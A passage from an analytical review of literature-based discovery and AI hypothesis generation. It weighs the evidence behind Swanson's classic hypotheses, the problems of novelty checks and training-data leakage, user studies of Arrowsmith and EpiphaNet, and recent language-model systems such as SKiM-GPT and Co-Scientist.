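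*Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in machine learning, the field closest to alignment research. Its system reads a topic's papers in successive time windows and updates its summary of the field before proposing hypotheses. Later papers supported at least one of its hypotheses on 36 of 50 topics (72%), compared with 30% for a model given a single prompt. The system cost about $3 per topic. The improvement is large, but these figures don't measure the share of hypotheses that later papers supported, and a system that proposes more hypotheses has more chances to succeed.

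### When the model has already read the later papers

Memorised training data is as much of a problem for prediction tests as for rediscovery tests. Viviers and colleagues cut off their literature at 2019, but the ideas came from a March 2026 version of GPT 5.4. Its training data very probably covered the intervening years and may have included some of the target papers. The 10.8% could therefore be too high even for an upper bound, although any memorised material did not help with vaccines.

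Checking that the target papers are missing from the training data does not rule out leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how information can also reach a model through other text written between the test's cutoff date and the end of training. A model trained on news and reviews from 2023 can favour research directions that attracted attention after 2019, even if its training data included none of the papers it has to predict.

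Such leakage is also hard to detect. Comparing results on older and newer test items, as FIRE-Bench's developers did, can miss it. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) describes a similar check on forecasts of whether phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion, and the check appeared to show no leakage. Yet every model could name most of the trials from their registry numbers, including those in the newest group. Almost all the trials had reached their main completion date before the models' training ended, so even the newest group was not really new to them. Naming a trial does not prove that a model remembers its outcome, but the models' ability to do so makes the check's result hard to trust.

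*ForeSci* (2026) tests judgement about the future of AI research. It searches the answers for named methods, datasets and papers that did not exist at the cutoff date. This catches a model that mentions a later method by name, but not one that steers towards the same method in general terms. The paper acknowledges that it does not measure contamination of the training data.

One remedy is to train models only on text from before the cutoff date. *SciTBERT* (2026) presents a family of such models for scientific papers and patents. The cutoff also applies to the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that a model processes, because a tokenizer built from recent text may represent a later technical term as a single unit. However, these models classify and compare texts, and training a separate large model that can write hypotheses for every cutoff date would be very expensive.

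Evaluators can instead use only papers that appeared after the model's training ended. Ke and colleagues did this in their similarity test by choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge stopped in September 2021, though this meant testing a weaker model than the one they used elsewhere. With a current model, evaluators have to record its proposals and wait for new papers. In medicine that could take many years, but machine learning moves fast enough for a year of new papers to provide a useful test of alignment research proposals.

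## What clinical trials, laboratory work and literature checks found

Two terms may appear together in a later paper because a treatment works, because it fails, or because somebody suggested it. Researchers have to test the treatment in patients, or at least in animals, to find out whether it works, and they have rarely done this for LBD hypotheses. Twenty-two years after the fish oil paper, Kostoff (2008) wrote in *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?* that he knew of no major clinical trial of an LBD hypothesis. Most of the relevant trials are small, or began for reasons unrelated to LBD.

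### Fish oil for Raynaud's

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah ran the trial that Swanson cited. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. At each visit they cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, the median time in the fish oil group rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks.

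The benefit was limited to primary Raynaud's, so the main comparison involved only 20 people. Of 11 primary patients on fish oil who had an attack in the first test, five had none at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. DiGiacomo and colleagues give a p-value of 0.05 for this difference. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for numbers this small, gives about 0.16, so they presumably used another method. Finger blood pressure in very cold water also improved more with fish oil, which somewhat strengthens the result.

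Swanson quoted an early report's conclusion, which covered Raynaud's patients in general. The full paper, published a year later, limited that conclusion to patients with the primary form. It is also unclear whether Swanson influenced the trial. Kremer had already tested fish oil in rheumatoid arthritis, and the paper's stated rationale is that fish oil helps blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, so the Albany group might well have tried it without Swanson's work.

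A later review, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009), pooled 20 randomised trials of various treatments, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. Most of the trials were of poor quality and dated from before 1990, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. The record of a more recent trial, *Nutritional Strategies to Increase Nitric Oxide Signaling in Raynaud's Phenomenon*, states that no complementary therapy has proven effective and that calcium channel blockers remain the first drugs to try.

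So the best-known success of LBD rests on one small trial that nobody seems to have repeated on a larger scale.

### Magnesium for migraine

Swanson's second hypothesis has held up better, although it was less new. Jain and colleagues had reported low magnesium in migraine patients in 1985, three years before Swanson's paper. Other researchers soon found more evidence. *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989) reports brain scans showing low magnesium during attacks.

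Blood tests gave inconsistent results, possibly because most of them measured total magnesium rather than ionised magnesium, the part that is free to act in the body. In the early 1990s, researchers in New York found low ionised magnesium in 42% of patients who were having a migraine attack, although the average total magnesium in their blood was normal.

Two placebo-controlled trials published in 1996 had conflicting results on whether magnesium supplements help. Peikert and colleagues gave 81 patients magnesium or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the last month, attacks had fallen by 42% with magnesium and 16% with the placebo. Pfaffenrath and colleagues stopped their trial of 69 patients early because magnesium was doing no better than the placebo. About 29% of patients in each group improved.

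The trials used different magnesium salts, somewhat different doses and different outcome measures. Peikert and colleagues counted attacks, while Pfaffenrath and colleagues counted patients whose migraines became at least 50% shorter or milder. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the disagreement.

In 2012, the American Academy of Neurology and the American Headache Society rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine. They later withdrew the guideline over the safety of another supplement, butterbur. Some headache specialists recommend magnesium to all their patients because it is cheap and fairly safe, and routine blood tests can't show who is deficient. Magnesium is a reasonable treatment to offer, but the evidence for it is modest, and doctors might have arrived at it without Swanson's work.

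### Oestrogen, indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease

In 1996, Smalheiser and Swanson published two short papers on Alzheimer's disease. The links themselves were already in the literature. When Preiss and Stevenson replicated the work, they had to remove 25 articles that already connected oestrogen with Alzheimer's and six that connected it with indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug.

One of their explanations for the lower rate of Alzheimer's among women on hormone therapy was that oestrogen acts as an antioxidant. Indomethacin had seemed to slow patients' decline in a small trial in 1993, but they warned about the drug because other research suggested that it could interfere with acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that Alzheimer's patients already lack.

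Large trials later undermined the observation about oestrogen. The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study gave 4,532 women aged 65 or over either oestrogen with a progestin or a placebo. In 2003 the investigators reported 40 cases of probable dementia in the hormone group and 21 in the placebo group. In an earlier trial by Mulnard and colleagues, a year of oestrogen did not slow Alzheimer's in women who already had it. Some researchers still think hormone therapy might help if women start it nearer to menopause, which these trials did not test.

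Smalheiser and Swanson had therefore offered explanations for a protective effect that may not exist. Women who chose hormone therapy tended to be healthier and better educated than those who did not, which could account for much of the original association. Closed discovery does not guard against this error, because a search for linking terms will usually find some whether or not the effect is real.

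Trial evidence did not support the warning about indomethacin either, though the test was weak. De Jong and colleagues gave 51 Alzheimer's patients indomethacin or a placebo for a year. The indomethacin group declined slightly less, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Larger trials of related drugs found no benefit. Aisen and colleagues reported in 2003 that neither naproxen nor rofecoxib slowed the disease in 351 patients. A prevention trial with about 2,500 older people stopped treatment early over concerns about heart risks, and found no sign that naproxen or celecoxib protected them.

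### Predictions tested in the laboratory

Animal and tissue experiments are faster than clinical trials, so researchers can test a prediction soon after a system makes it. In 2004, Wren and colleagues searched for drugs that shared many linking terms with cardiac hypertrophy, a harmful thickening of the heart muscle. Chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic, ranked highly, and it reduced the thickening when they gave it to mice.

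Kostoff accepts the mouse result but doubts that chlorpromazine could ever help patients. The drug can disturb the heart's rhythm, and there are reports of sudden deaths. Two specialists told Kostoff there was not enough evidence to pursue it for people with cardiac hypertrophy. Kostoff thinks the side effects may even have raised the drug's rank. A drug that often harms the heart will appear in many papers about the heart, and a system that counts shared terms can't distinguish harm from benefit.

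An experiment can also succeed when the reasoning behind it was faulty. In *Using Literature Based Discovery to Gain Insights Into the Metabolomic Processes*, Henry, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2021) used blood samples from cardiac arrest survivors to identify 22 substances whose levels changed after resuscitation. They then ranked diseases by how many of these substances the literature mentioned near each one. "Cardiac arrest" itself came first, "disease" came second, and fish-eye disease, a rare inherited disorder that clouds the cornea, came third.

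People with fish-eye disease partly lack an enzyme called LCAT. Henry and colleagues noted that LCAT helps move omega-3 fatty acids out of the blood and into storage. They reasoned that a drug that blocked LCAT would leave more omega-3 in the blood after a cardiac arrest, which might help patients survive. In rats, an infusion of omega-3 after cardiac arrest improved heart function.

However, fish-eye disease probably ranked third by mistake. Its abbreviation is FED, and the system used software that matches words in abstracts to medical concepts. If the software took the word "fed" for the disease, it would have counted every study in which animals were fed an omega-3, choline or leucine as a link. That would explain how such a rare disease appeared near one omega-3 fatty acid 503 times. The abbreviation for the next disease on the list, Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, is WAS, which could have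 caused the same confusion. Painful bladder syndrome also ranked highly, and it shares the abbreviation PBS with a salt solution that biologists often use.

The rat experiment tested omega-3, not LCAT, so it doesn't support the hypothesis. Earlier studies had linked omega-3 with a lower risk of cardiac arrest, which made a benefit plausible even without the evidence from fish-eye disease. The new part of the proposal, that LCAT would make a good drug target, remained untested.

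Bakkar and colleagues ran a stronger test, using IBM's Watson to study amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Mutations in several RNA-binding proteins cause ALS. Watson analyzed published text about those proteins, then ranked nearly 1,500 other RNA-binding proteins by how closely the text about them resembled it. Eight of the top ten turned out to be linked to ALS. Five of these links were new, and the researchers confirmed them by showing that the proteins were altered in tissue from patients.

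This is an impressive result for a list of 1,500, and the researchers reported on the whole top ten instead of picking one protein. But an altered protein may be a consequence of the disease rather than a cause, since dying nerve cells change in many ways. It would also help to know how many of the lower-ranked proteins are altered in ALS. If a third of them are, finding five new ones in the top ten is less remarkable.

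### Baricitinib for COVID-19

The clearest clinical success came from a knowledge graph, a database that stores relations between drugs, proteins and diseases, many of them extracted from papers. In early 2020, Richardson and colleagues at the company BenevolentAI searched one for existing drugs that might treat the new coronavirus. They focused on AAK1, a protein that helps some viruses enter cells. Of 378 known AAK1 inhibitors, 47 were approved medicines, and six of those inhibited AAK1 strongly. The team chose baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, because it seemed likely to reach an effective dose without severe side effects.

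The suggestion to treat COVID-19 with baricitinib appeared in February 2020, before anyone had tried the drug on patients with the disease. In the largest trial, RECOVERY, 8,156 people in hospital received the usual care with or without baricitinib. About 14% of those on usual care alone died within 28 days, compared with 12% of those who also received baricitinib. Many of the patients were already taking a steroid, so baricitinib helped on top of the best existing treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for hospital patients with COVID-19 in 2022.

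Baricitinib probably helped mostly by calming the immune system, as it does in arthritis. Richardson and colleagues had mentioned inflammation too, but they were searching for a drug that would keep the virus out of cells. As with fish oil, a trial can confirm that a treatment works without confirming the linking term. This makes no difference to patients, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the same reasoning to find the next drug.

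### Proposals that were already in print

A hypothesis can also fail because someone has already published it. Checking for this takes much less work than testing whether a treatment works, but developers have often done it badly. In a 2007 letter to the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics*, Kostoff examined three discoveries that Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt had reported from their system, LitLinker, and found that none was new. In the 2008 chapter, Kostoff extended the check to other systems.

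| Proposed link | System's literature ended | What Kostoff found |
|---|---|---|
| LitLinker's example for Alzheimer's disease | End of 2003 | Several earlier references |
| LitLinker's example for migraine | End of 2003 | Several earlier references |
| LitLinker's example for schizophrenia | End of 2003 | An earlier patent |
| Curcumin and multiple sclerosis | November 2003 | A paper from June 2002 |
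| Curcumin and Crohn's disease | November 2003 | A conference abstract and a paper from 2002 |
| Curcumin and glaucoma | November 2003 | A patent granted in 2003 |
| Macular degeneration and hearing loss | February 2003 | 13 earlier articles |

The LitLinker cases are especially a problem for time-sliced tests. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt checked LitLinker's output against papers published after 2003, so their test could count a link as a correct prediction even if it was already in print.

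Part of the problem was that the LitLinker and curcumin systems searched the subject headings that librarians assign to each article in MEDLINE, rather than the text of papers. There were only about 22,500 headings, which made the search manageable, but indexers sometimes leave one out. A missing heading hardly matters for most searches, but one missed article is enough to make a claim of novelty false. Kostoff found the earlier work by searching for the developers' own terms in the text of papers and in patents.

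Kostoff also thinks the curcumin links were predictable. More than 400 papers discussed the effect of curcumin, an ingredient of turmeric, on inflammation. Anyone could have suggested it for any disease that involves inflammation, so somebody probably had. When many researchers work on a substance, a promising use that none of them has mentioned should arouse suspicion. An earlier system had proposed insulin for Huntington's disease because of similarities between that disease and diabetes. But researchers had already given insulin to mice with both conditions, and would presumably have noticed if it had helped with Huntington's. A specialist told Kostoff there was no reason to expect it to help.

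Kostoff's own procedure has four steps. He first searches the main databases for any paper that mentions both terms, then looks for citations between the two literatures, and then searches patents. Finally, he asks experts on the problem whether they have seen the idea before, and experts on the proposed solution whether it could plausibly apply.

Pratt and Yetisgen-Yildiz published *Response to "Validating discovery in literature-based discovery"* (2007) in the same journal. Moreau still treats Kostoff's case as proven, and points out that the reviewers of the original paper had presumably checked the three examples without noticing a problem. Moreau blames the lack of an agreed definition of a discovery. That may be part of the reason, but a reviewer could have found the earlier references by searching for the two terms, without settling the definition.

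Whether an idea counts as a discovery depends on how strict the test is, though. Patents often claim a treatment for a long list of diseases, and a line in a Japanese patent for a turmeric drink doesn't mean that any eye doctor knew about the treatment. Kostoff allows that a known but neglected idea can count as an "innovation" if drawing attention to it would speed up its use. By the strictest standard, even Swanson's fish oil hypothesis might not count as a discovery. Papers from the late 1970s and early 1980s had discussed fish oil for vascular disease, including peripheral vascular disease, which many doctors take to include Raynaud's. Kostoff leaves the question open.

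### What a hit rate from these cases can mean

These five cases are not a random sample of what LBD systems propose. Baricitinib worked, magnesium probably works, and fish oil may work for some patients, while the ideas about oestrogen and indomethacin did badly. Counting the first three as successes gives a rate of three in five, which would be far too high for a typical proposal.

People choose which hypotheses to test. Swanson, Richardson and Wren all passed over many candidates and chose ones that made sense to them, and doctors then decided which were worth a trial. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on Substack, is too harsh in describing Swanson's method as a way of finding "post-hoc evidence to support subjective speculation". Gathering evidence for a hunch is useful, and Swanson's papers made his evidence easy for others to check.

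Publication is a second filter, because a laboratory that tests a computer's suggestion and finds nothing has little reason to write a paper about it. Suppose a system proposes 100 hypotheses and five are good. Experts choose ten to test, including four of the good ones, so 40% of the tests succeed. If the researchers publish all four successes but only two of the six failures, the published success rate is 67%. Tests of randomly chosen proposals would succeed about 5% of the time.

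These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. BenevolentAI is well known for baricitinib, but much less so for an eczema drug whose target it also chose with its own software. In 2023 the company reported that the eczema drug had failed to reduce itching or inflammation in a trial. Researchers and companies proposed many other existing drugs for COVID-19 in 2020, and few of them helped.

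Some failures do get published. Henry and colleagues write that many claimed LBD discoveries "have failed to withstand empirical evaluation and expert assessment". Those cases aren't a random sample either, because Kostoff selected examples to show that developers had been careless. He says that many more exist but doesn't report how many proposals passed the same check. His group also claims to have generated hundreds of potential discoveries for each disease it studied, which count as neither successes nor failures if nobody tests them.

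The Watson study comes closest to giving a usable hit rate, because the researchers reported results for all ten proteins they took from the top of a ranked list. Five of the ten were both new and linked to ALS. Even if those ten were typical of such a system's output, a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

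## How scientists have used these systems

In his 2012 review, *Literature-based discovery: Beyond the ABCs*, Neil Smalheiser, who developed Arrowsmith with Swanson, counted only "a score or so" of papers proposing hypotheses credited to LBD systems. This was 26 years after the fish oil paper, and few of the papers tested their hypotheses. The later OECD essay by Smalheiser and colleagues gives a similar figure, roughly 25 hypotheses, most of them from people who build LBD tools or work in bioinformatics. By 2021, 1,928 publications had "literature-based discovery" as a keyword, so researchers have written about the method far more often than they have published hypotheses produced with it.

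Smalheiser had three explanations for the low count: scientists may hide how they arrived at an idea, do the same reasoning by hand, or not know that the tools exist. If they hide their sources, LBD has had more influence than the count suggests. There is some evidence for this. Swanson found in 1993 that later authors had read his papers but rarely cited them. If scientists do the reasoning by hand, then combining literatures is common and the software adds little.

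Some scientists probably also don't use these tools because they haven't heard of them. Most researchers in literature-based discovery present their work at informatics conferences, which few laboratory scientists attend, and biomedical courses don't teach students to search systematically for hypotheses. Better publicity could increase use, but only if scientists who know about the software find it worth using.

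### The Arrowsmith field tests

A five-year project that began in 2001 trained working neuroscientists to use Arrowsmith. *Collaborative development of the Arrowsmith two node search interface* (Smalheiser, Torvik and colleagues, 2006) lists eight testers: two graduate students, three postdocs, a staff scientist and two principal investigators, one of whom was Smalheiser. The testers chose their own searches, completed more than 125 and recorded them in electronic notebooks. A project manager phoned each tester every week. The team at first had an engineer with no biomedical training help with the searches, to avoid steering the testers towards particular topics.

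The testers used Arrowsmith for closed discovery, which its developers call a two-node search because the user names both literatures at the start. The developers recommended checking what was already known about the two topics together before running a narrow search for indirect links. As far as they know, no tester did this. Most typed a quick query, scanned a page or two of results for a few relevant papers, and moved on. The developers write that an information scientist might consider this careless, but the same people handled electron microscopes and brain scanners with care, so the developers concluded that the testers chose to search this way.

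How scientists used Arrowsmith also depended on their seniority. Principal investigators used it to assess hypotheses and write grant proposals. Graduate students mostly looked up specific facts, because they had little say in which experiments their laboratory ran and didn't feel free to pursue a link into another discipline.

The developers describe eleven searches relevant to a hypothesis. The table shows five of them. A neurologist from outside the project, who had learned about Arrowsmith on a short course, ran the last one.

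| Literatures compared | What the scientist wanted to know | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Creatine kinase and amyloid precursor protein | Whether an unexpected interaction between the two proteins was important | Laboratory experiments suggested that one protein stabilises the other, and the tester applied for a grant |
| A glutamate receptor and Lewy bodies (protein clumps found in Parkinson's disease) | Whether changes in the receptor help the clumps to form | Mice that develop such clumps had more of the receptor, and the tester applied for funding |
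| Theta rhythm (a brain wave) and the growth of new neurons | Whether two things involved in memory are connected | The tester predicted that losing REM sleep would slow the growth of new neurons |
| Two antibiotics and memory | Whether protein production inside mitochondria affects memory | A suggestion for further experiments |
| Sildenafil (Viagra) and Parkinson's disease | Whether there was a reason to try the drug | The manufacturer funded a study in animals |

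The REM sleep prediction comes closest to a discovery made with the software. The tester had no money for the experiment, but other laboratories soon reported that sleep loss does slow the growth of new cells in the hippocampus. The effect was not specific to REM sleep, however. The receptor result is weaker because mice with Lewy bodies could have more of the receptor as a result of the disease, in which case the receptor would not explain how the clumps form.

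These cases show that trained scientists could fit Arrowsmith into their work and sometimes ran experiments because of it, but not how often it helped. The testers were co-authors of the paper, and nobody compared them with similar scientists who used only an ordinary search engine. The developers say they did not try to assess Arrowsmith's performance, partly because they kept changing the software during the tests.

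Several testers also asked for databases in psychology, engineering and computer science. Licensing restrictions made this impossible, so Arrowsmith could connect one part of medicine with another but not medicine with a distant discipline.

### Recorded sessions with EpiphaNet

EpiphaNet draws a network of the terms most closely related to whatever the user enters. Cohen, Whitfield and colleagues (*EpiphaNet*, 2010) recorded ten sessions with it, each lasting 20 to 51 minutes. Whitfield, a co-author and an expert on the molecular biology of vitamin D, was the subject in nine of the sessions, and an advanced undergraduate was the subject in the other.

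EpiphaNet displayed about 300 associations in an average session, and the user called about nine of them (3%) surprising. That is a respectable yield for an expert searching within their own subject. Users looked up an average of six associations per session in other databases. Unlike the other users, the undergraduate entered broad terms such as "aging" and explored the networks in less depth. It is hard to tell from one student whether inexperience was the reason, but the result fits Swanson and Smalheiser's view that recognising a useful link takes expertise.

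Many of the surprising links had already been published. In one session, Whitfield looked for a connection between the vitamin D receptor and the prostate, and EpiphaNet returned prostate-specific antigen, the protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer. A literature search confirmed that this link had already been published. In another session, the abbreviation MRP8 stood for two different proteins.

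EpiphaNet could find links that were new to the literature. In a time-sliced test on 500 terms, an average of 4.2 of its top ten suggestions appeared with the starting term in later papers, although Cohen and colleagues thought that few such predictions would count as discoveries. Users could hide every link already in the literature, but they seldom did. Cohen and colleagues concluded that their subjects cared more about connections that were "new to them" than "new to science", and stopped aiming for fully automated discovery.

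This makes sense for a working scientist. A published result from an unfamiliar field can change an experiment just as much as an unpublished one, and it is more likely to be true. But it means most LBD evaluations measure something users don't especially want. Time-sliced tests remove known links before scoring, and Kostoff's standard counts a link already in print as a failure.

Known links can also help users judge the system. In *Emerging areas in literature-based discovery*, Sebastian and Smalheiser (2023) describe how users in Henry and colleagues' cardiac arrest study benefited from seeing well-known connections alongside the indirect ones, because familiar results gave them confidence that the system could detect something meaningful. The users also skimmed past general terms so quickly that removing these beforehand seemed less important than developers had assumed. That probably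 holds only for short lists, since Arrowsmith's unfiltered lists ran to hundreds or thousands of terms and most of its testers found them too long to scan.

### Help with choosing a hypothesis

Smalheiser's main lesson from this experience was that researchers already have too many hypotheses and want help choosing among them. Open discovery produces more of them, while a two-node search gathers evidence about whether a hypothesis the scientist already holds is worth testing experimentally.

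The search is useful for this only if it puts the best linking terms near the top. When a colleague of the developers compared the literatures on retinal detachment and aortic aneurysm, Arrowsmith found 741 shared terms. The colleague wanted diseases that can cause both conditions, so a filter removed every term that was not a disease. One of the remaining terms was Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and article titles in each literature confirmed that it can involve both conditions.

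Another filter discarded terms that appeared in only one paper on either side, which removed about three-quarters of the list. Testers thought they lost very few interesting terms. The filter is slightly odd for a method meant to find neglected results, since a result that everyone has overlooked may well appear in only one paper.

The testers had marked the linking terms they found relevant, and these terms shared certain features across searches. The developers later used those features to build a statistical model, and Arrowsmith now ranks terms by the estimated probability that a user will find them relevant.

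That probability differs from the probability that the hypothesis is true. Smalheiser and Swanson found plausible terms linking oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease, but large trials later found no protective effect. A tool for choosing between hypotheses also has to give people reasons to drop some of them. No scientist in the eleven Arrowsmith examples abandoned a hypothesis because the links were weak or missing. The developers picked these examples to show what the software could do, so testers may have dropped other ideas in cases nobody described. Still, there is little evidence that two-node search helps scientists reject bad hypotheses rather than find support for the ones they already like.

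### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Scientists have adopted language models far more readily than they adopted LBD software. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports that, of more than 1,800 scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The share among scientists in general is presumably lower.

In the full study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found a pattern similar to the one in the Arrowsmith tests. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate, which resembles open discovery. When they were working on a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it, much as Arrowsmith's testers brought their own hypotheses to a two-node search. But Arrowsmith displays the titles behind each link and leaves the evaluation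 to the user, while a chatbot can also evaluate the idea.

Such verdicts may not be reliable. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses related to their own papers for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. The scientists cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was new. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists.

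Smalheiser's complaint about too many hypotheses has become more pressing. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while 25% had a smaller one. The scientists also reported more insights from other fields, which LBD was supposed to provide. Some, however, had shifted towards safer questions.

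Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Checking AI output also takes time. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

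These figures are scientists' own estimates. The respondents came from online panels, so the sample may include too many frequent AI users. The backlogs could also have grown for other reasons, such as tighter budgets. A longer list of ideas isn't necessarily a problem, since a scientist who can test five hypotheses should do better choosing from 50 than from ten, provided they can tell which are good. If the extra 40 are mostly poor and hard to distinguish from the rest, the five they choose may be worse than before.

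How quickly a backlog clears depends on the field. Codreanu notes that a mathematical proof can be checked against formal rules, whereas a predicted protein function has to be tested in a laboratory and a living system. James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that automation still works mostly for some chemistry experiments and is much harder with animals. Alignment experiments that run entirely on computers avoid the difficulty of automating laboratory work, but they still take computing time, and someone has to interpret the results.

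### The cap on preprints

Scientists and moderators also have more papers to check. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science, including most who work on AI, post their papers on the preprint server arXiv before or instead of publishing them in a journal. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. In that last month, staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

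In October 2026 arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. arXiv's moderators don't do full peer review, but even their fairly light check had become difficult at this volume.

The limit is a crude way to reduce the load, because it treats careful and careless papers alike. It does give authors a reason to pick their best work, since rejected papers count towards the total (Avasthi, 2026). Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on volunteers' time instead of on how much science people are doing. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns to submit, because the rule applies only to the person who uploads the paper.

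## Hypotheses and research ideas written by language models

Unlike older LBD systems that only counted shared terms, a language model can identify from a sentence whether a drug treats a disease, causes it or has no effect on it. It can also use context to distinguish the word "fed" in a study of rats on an omega-3 diet from "FED", the abbreviation for fish-eye disease.

Language models can also write the argument for a link, which Arrowsmith left to the user. A model can explain why a drug might help and propose an experiment to test it. This saves the user work, but it makes bad candidates harder to spot. A reader can easily dismiss "set of teeth" as a term linking fish oil to Raynaud's, but is much more likely to accept a fluent paragraph about a plausible but false mechanism.

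### Checking candidate links against abstracts

In *SKiM-GPT*, Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the output of their older system, SKiM. SKiM takes lists of A, B and C terms and searches PubMed abstracts for pairs that appear together more often than expected by chance. Someone looking for an Alzheimer's drug might enter the disease as A, about 19,000 human genes as the Bs and every approved drug as the Cs.

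The user then writes a hypothesis with placeholders for the terms, such as "drug C treats disease A through its effect on gene B". A small language model discards abstracts irrelevant to the hypothesis. A larger one reads the rest and scores the hypothesis from −2 (the abstracts strongly refute it) to +2 (they strongly support it). The user sees the score, the model's reasons and the abstracts.

Four experts and SKiM-GPT scored the same 14 hypotheses. Their agreement, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 0 is expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. SKiM-GPT's median score fell within the range of the experts' scores for 12 of the hypotheses. But all four experts co-wrote the paper, and two of them had chosen the hypotheses. The experts and SKiM-GPT also worked from the same abstracts, so the test shows that SKiM-GPT's scores based on abstracts are close to these experts'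 scores, not whether the drugs work.

In another test, SKiM-GPT scored the 20 highest-ranked links between breast cancer, a gene and a drug. It accepted 16 correct links and rejected three wrong ones. The remaining link involved the gene SLN and isosulfan blue. In papers on breast cancer, SLN usually means sentinel lymph node, and isosulfan blue is a dye that surgeons use to find those nodes. The filter discarded every abstract, so the model had nothing to score. Freeman and colleagues count this as a failure because the link deserved a negative score.

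Most of the 16 accepted links were established treatments, such as olaparib for cancers with BRCA mutations, so this test doesn't show how well SKiM-GPT judges new ideas. The test also included too few bad links to measure how often SKiM-GPT accepts one. A judge that accepted half of all bad links would still reject three in a row one time in eight. On a long list where one candidate in 2,000 was good, a judge that accepted every good link and only 1% of the bad ones would still accept about 20 bad links for each good one.

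Freeman and colleagues also checked whether the model relied on the abstracts or on its memory. Without abstracts, it strongly endorsed 20 approved breast cancer drugs, presumably from memory. When the researchers supplied fake abstracts reporting that the drugs did not work, it endorsed that hypothesis instead. The researchers wanted the model to rely on the abstracts, but a system that relies on them this heavily will also follow a paper that is wrong.

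Each expert needed about eight and a half hours to read 159 abstracts, while SKiM-GPT took 14 minutes and cost $8.62. At that price, reading one abstract for each of the 131 million candidates on Preiss and Stevenson's best list would cost about $7 million, so the list still has to be shortened first.

### Proposals tested in the laboratory

In Google's Co-Scientist, a scientist sets a goal and a team of language-model agents proposes hypotheses, criticises them and ranks them through a series of debates. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses experimental data and uses the results to propose the next experiment, which people then carry out. *Nature* published papers on both systems in May 2026, about a year after their first versions appeared.

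| System | Proposal | Laboratory result | What was already in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Five existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | Three inhibited leukaemia cells | Earlier evidence for some of them, including a small trial of binimetinib in patients |
| Co-Scientist | Three further compounds for the same disease | One, KIRA6, inhibited the cells | Little or nothing on their use in this leukaemia |
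| Co-Scientist | Three drugs for liver fibrosis (scarring) | Two reduced fibrosis in human liver cells | Evidence that drugs of these kinds reduce fibrosis |
| Co-Scientist | How certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria | Matched the scientists' own unpublished experiments | Most of the pieces of the answer, in separate papers |
| Robin | Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for dry macular degeneration | Helped retinal cells clear away debris | Work on related drugs for the wet form of the disease |

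These results are good, but they come from cells in a dish, and many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish don't help patients. The trial of binimetinib in leukaemia patients, published in 2019, had already found little benefit. Scientists also chose which leukaemia drugs to test from a longer list, so the successes don't show how often Co-Scientist's proposals would work overall.

According to Google DeepMind (2026), the Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz chose two other drugs for the fibrosis test himself because they featured prominently in the literature, and neither helped. This suggests that Co-Scientist did more than pick the most discussed drugs. However, if two of the five drugs worked and Co-Scientist had picked its three at random, it would have included both 30% of the time. A specialist told *New Scientist* that the drugs Co-Scientist suggested were already well known to reduce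 fibrosis.

The bacterial case is closer to what Swanson had in mind. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how the same piece of DNA gets into many species of bacteria. It travels inside a particle that uses a tail from a virus, and different tails attach to different bacteria. Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after two days, before the team had published it.

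The papers the team gave Co-Scientist included one from 2023 that described how these elements take tails from viruses. The researchers had assumed that this happened only inside a single infected cell. Penadés told *New Scientist* that the parts of the answer had all been published separately and the system put them together. The model could not have memorised the final paper, which makes this a better test of rediscovery than the fish oil case. But the scientists had supplied the question and some of the most relevant papers, so Co-Scientist did not have to find the right two literatures among thousands.

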